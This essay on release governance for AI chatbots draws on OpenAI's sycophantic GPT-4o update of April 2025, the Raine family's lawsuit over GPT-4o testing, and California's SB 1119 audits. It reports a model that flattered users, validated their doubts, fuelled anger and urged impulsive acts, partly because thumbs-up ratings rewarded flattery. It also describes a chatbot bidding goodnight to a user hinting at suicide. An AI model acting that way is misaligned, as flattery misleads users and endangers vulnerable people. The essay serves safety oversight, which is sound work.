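The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model more sycophantic, partly because a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

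Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

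Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. It launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

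*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's report on a *New York Times* investigation, says the version won its A/B test because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management put engagement first and approved it anyway. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

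If nobody recognised the fault, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, but if staff named the fault and managers overruled them, the company needed someone with the power to refuse a release. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was following automated tests and A/B results over the judgement of people who had used the model.

He is right about this case, but a company can't cancel a release every time an expert feels uneasy. It can delay the release for a few days and test for whatever worries the expert. For example, testers could spend an afternoon submitting the same bad poem as the user's own and as a stranger's, then compare the replies. More A/B testing of the same kind would not have helped, because users who enjoy flattery give it good ratings.

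OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Who can refuse and what they write down

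The person who approves a release should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. They need a clinician's advice on the results of the crisis tests and the authority to delay the launch without asking permission. If the chief executive can overrule them, the chief executive should have to sign a written explanation. Approval by many departments is not a substitute for having such a person, as Meta's content standards showed.

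Refusing a release can also do harm. If a new version misses half as many crisis referrals as the current one, delaying it leaves users with the worse version. The approver should therefore compare the new version with the current one as well as with the thresholds, and may sometimes be right to release a version that narrowly fails a threshold.

The approver can also hold back part of a product and release the rest. Meta did this in 2026 when it withheld its AI characters from teenagers, and OpenAI did it when it postponed its adult mode.

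Specification 12 of the FTC's order is a good template for the written record. It covers the first version of each product and every later version with materially different or improved features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability. For each assessment, the company had to report:

- the version and the date it went live
- which negative effects the company looked for and found
- the main metrics and thresholds it used
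- every safeguard it considered or tested, including those for particular age groups, and why it rejected any of them
- the job titles, expertise and credentials of the people who did the assessment
- the job title and expertise of whoever approved the release

The entry on rejected safeguards is probably the most useful, because some teams would decide differently if they had to write down their reason. Suppose a team tries removing "I miss you" notifications, finds that 8% fewer users return the next day, and keeps the notifications. Someone then has to write "rejected because fewer users came back" in a document that a regulator may read.

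Each accepted risk should have an owner and an expiry date, because without the date a temporary exception can easily become permanent. An entry might record that in 4 of 1,600 test conversations the chatbot cheerfully said goodnight to a user who had hinted at suicide, that a second classifier now checks farewells, and that the approver accepts the remaining risk until 1 March.

A company that keeps no written record will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Its lawyers may prefer a shorter record, since a grieving family could obtain it in court, but SB 1119 will require much of this record anyway.

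### The dispute over GPT-4o's testing time

Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI did not leave enough time to test GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. His father told a Senate hearing that the company had compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch before a competing Google product (Raine, 2025).

The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Sam Altman learned that Google would unveil its new model on 14 May, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It quotes an unnamed employee as saying that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

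The complaint also criticises the tests themselves. It infers from OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o with single harmful questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on one such test, which covered instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% when OpenAI used multi-turn conversations.

OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats of Adam, the teenager, but does not discuss how long the tests took. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company's answer ignored the allegation that testing was inadequate, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not at Fault in 16-Year-Old’s Death*.

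Both sides could be partly right if the testing was thorough but used only single messages. But the fall to 73.5% doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the newer test may also have used harder requests, and OpenAI may have run it on a later version of GPT-4o.

The evidence of a rushed week is also partly indirect. Matthew Raine and the complaint both take the one-week figure from press reports. Other families have repeated the claim in their own suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, but this adds no new evidence. The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the process was "squeezed", but that team assesses catastrophic risks rather than conversations with unhappy teenagers. OpenAI's dated test records could settle much of the dispute if the court sees them.

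Adam died eleven months after GPT-4o launched. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so the version he used in his last months was probably not the one the company tested in May 2024. Even if that test had been perfect, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether each update was safe to release.

### What counts as a new release

SB 1119 applies to a "substantial modification", defined as an update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. A team can't apply that definition just by asking its engineers how big a change is. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, but later concluded that no launch is small.

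| What changes | What may go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including a supplier's new version | Any behaviour can shift, even if the operator edits nothing | Everything |
| The system prompt | A new line contradicts or weakens a safety rule | Crises, prohibited statements and farewells |
| The memory | The chatbot loses a warning or brings back old despair | Conversations spread over several days |
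| A character | A new personality invites romance or poses as a therapist | Long conversations with that character |

A safer rule is to run a short, fixed set of conversations after every change, and to treat the change as a new release if any result moves by more than a set amount. The team should test the final combination of changes, because the April update's faults came from changes that had each looked fine alone. An operator that rents its model should ask the supplier to keep the old version available until the operator has finished testing the new one.

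On a platform where users write the characters, the operator can test typical kinds of character at length before release and rely on its character review for the rest.

A rule requiring a full round of tests before any change goes live needs an exception for emergencies. Such a rule would have left users with the faulty version of ChatGPT for longer on the Sunday night when OpenAI changed its system prompt. The operator could allow a change that only adds protection to go live before the tests, provided that the team runs them within a day or two.

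### California's risk assessments and audits

From 1 July 2027, SB 1119 will require an operator that admits minors to document a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to the text on CalMatters, the assessment must summarise the results of any tests for four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

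The assessment must also describe the operator's methods, name the public tests and research the operator consulted, and list any child safety experts who helped design new tests. If the operator used only public tests, it must explain why it ran no others. This rule discourages operators from tuning a product to public tests. The operator must then take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

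Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a court counted every young user as affected, negligently failing to do the risk assessment for a chatbot with 10,000 child users in California could cost $50 million. Families can sue under the act, but not over a missing risk assessment.

An existing operator must complete an independent audit by 1 January 2029, and an operator that launches after that date must complete one before making its chatbot public. Operators must then repeat the audit every two years. They also need one before making any substantial modification that, according to their own risk assessment, increases the risk to children. This requirement gives operators a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

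SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill that creates a state register of AI auditors. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, the day before SB 1119 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, just in time to meet the deadline in SB 1119, so the version written to work alongside AB 1405 should apply.

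That version omits several of the other's rules, including the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury and the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. AB 1405 supplies many of the missing rules. It bars registered auditors from auditing their own work, negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, or assigning anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work during the previous year. Auditors must also report any gaps in the evidence available to them.

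Auditors don't have to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. An operator that finishes its audit in 2028 may be able to use an auditor bound by little more than SB 1119's general requirement of independence. The state should open the register well before the deadline.

Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits until 2032. This spares small firms a large expense, but it probably also exempts most companies that sell only companions. Character.AI, whose business just sold for a little over $32 million, is very unlikely to have come near the limit. The companion apps did far worse than the general assistants in the largest published comparison, so for the first three years the audits will mostly not cover the products that most need them.

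The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter draft of the law, with annual audits, a yearly public report by the attorney general on compliance rates and deficiencies, and access for researchers to anonymised audit data. Under the final law, the operator sends the attorney general a summary of each audit and posts a shorter one on its own website. The attorney general can demand the full audit report only for cause, and must keep it confidential.

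### Connecticut's rule on capability

California's rule depends on whether an operator assessed the risks and took reasonable measures, while Connecticut's capability rule depends on which harmful interactions with minors are foreseeable. Connecticut's list of these interactions is broader than those of the other eleven states, according to Tobey and colleagues, and includes offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

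A record of a failure and its repair helps an operator in California but may count against it in Connecticut, even if the repair works well. Suppose a team finds one forbidden reply in 3,000 conversations and adds a filter that blocks nine in ten such replies. If the chatbot has 30,000 conversations a month with minors in Connecticut, the team should still expect about one forbidden reply a month to reach them.

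An operator of a general companion chatbot may decide to exclude minors in Connecticut, unless a court reads the state's rule narrowly. The operator of a maths tutor that declines other subjects has a much better case for admitting them. Skipping safety tests to avoid creating awkward evidence would be a bad choice, because everyone else in the industry may still be able to foresee a harmful exchange.

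### The first weeks

An operator can release a version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. How much the operator learns depends on the size of each stage. In a product with a million weekly users, the first 1% would include about 15 people at risk of suicide. If the chatbot mishandles a tenth of their conversations, the operator should expect only one or two failures in a week, and could easily see none. At 10% of users, it should expect about 15 failures. A small first stage can reveal common faults such as flattery, but the operator still has to rely mostly on simulated users to test how the chatbot handles crises.

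During a limited release, the team also has to look for the right things. OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release, and the company took users' approval as a reason to expand it. In the first weeks, the team should have people read a random sample of conversations from consenting users and compare the results with the thresholds. It should also watch late-night use, replies to farewells, referrals that users ignore, and complaints from parents. SB 1119 will require operators that admit minors to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and this should be working on the first day.

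The team needs to keep the conditions for withdrawal few. If it watches 20 measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks, and people will learn to ignore the alarms. Under a workable plan, the team might pause the rollout after one confirmed reply encouraging suicide, and restore the old version if it can reproduce the reply or if missed referrals exceed the release threshold.

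To prepare for restoring an old version, the team should rehearse the process, check that the old version can read memories saved by the new one, and tell users who may notice the change in their companion. Launching on a Monday also helps. OpenAI finished its April rollout on a Friday and discovered the problem over the weekend.

### Whether checklists and audits become paperwork

Critics of rules like these argue that companies will fill in forms without making anything safer, and research on hospitals partly supports them. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the authorities had pressed hospitals to adopt such checklists, and found no significant fall in deaths. Checklists may mainly help teams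 that want to use them.

The criticism applies fairly well to SB 1119's audits. The act defines an audit as a check on internal controls, processes and systems. The auditor must describe the tests the operator ran to see whether its safeguards work, but does not have to run its own. A chatbot that still fails too many children could therefore receive a clean report if the operator followed its own policies.

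Defenders of release procedures can argue that outcomes such as suicides are too rare, and have too many causes, to show in time whether a new version is safe. Procedures can at least make a warning harder to ignore. A written record also lets others find out later who knew what, which the Raines and OpenAI are now arguing about.

That reply justifies keeping records, but not limiting the audit to them. An auditor could run a few thousand conversations on the live product, using simulated users that the operator has never seen, and publish the failure rates. The conversations would cost only a few thousand dollars, though clinicians would also need time to write the simulated users' profiles and check the grades. California could require this of every operator that admits minors, including the smaller companies it now exempts.
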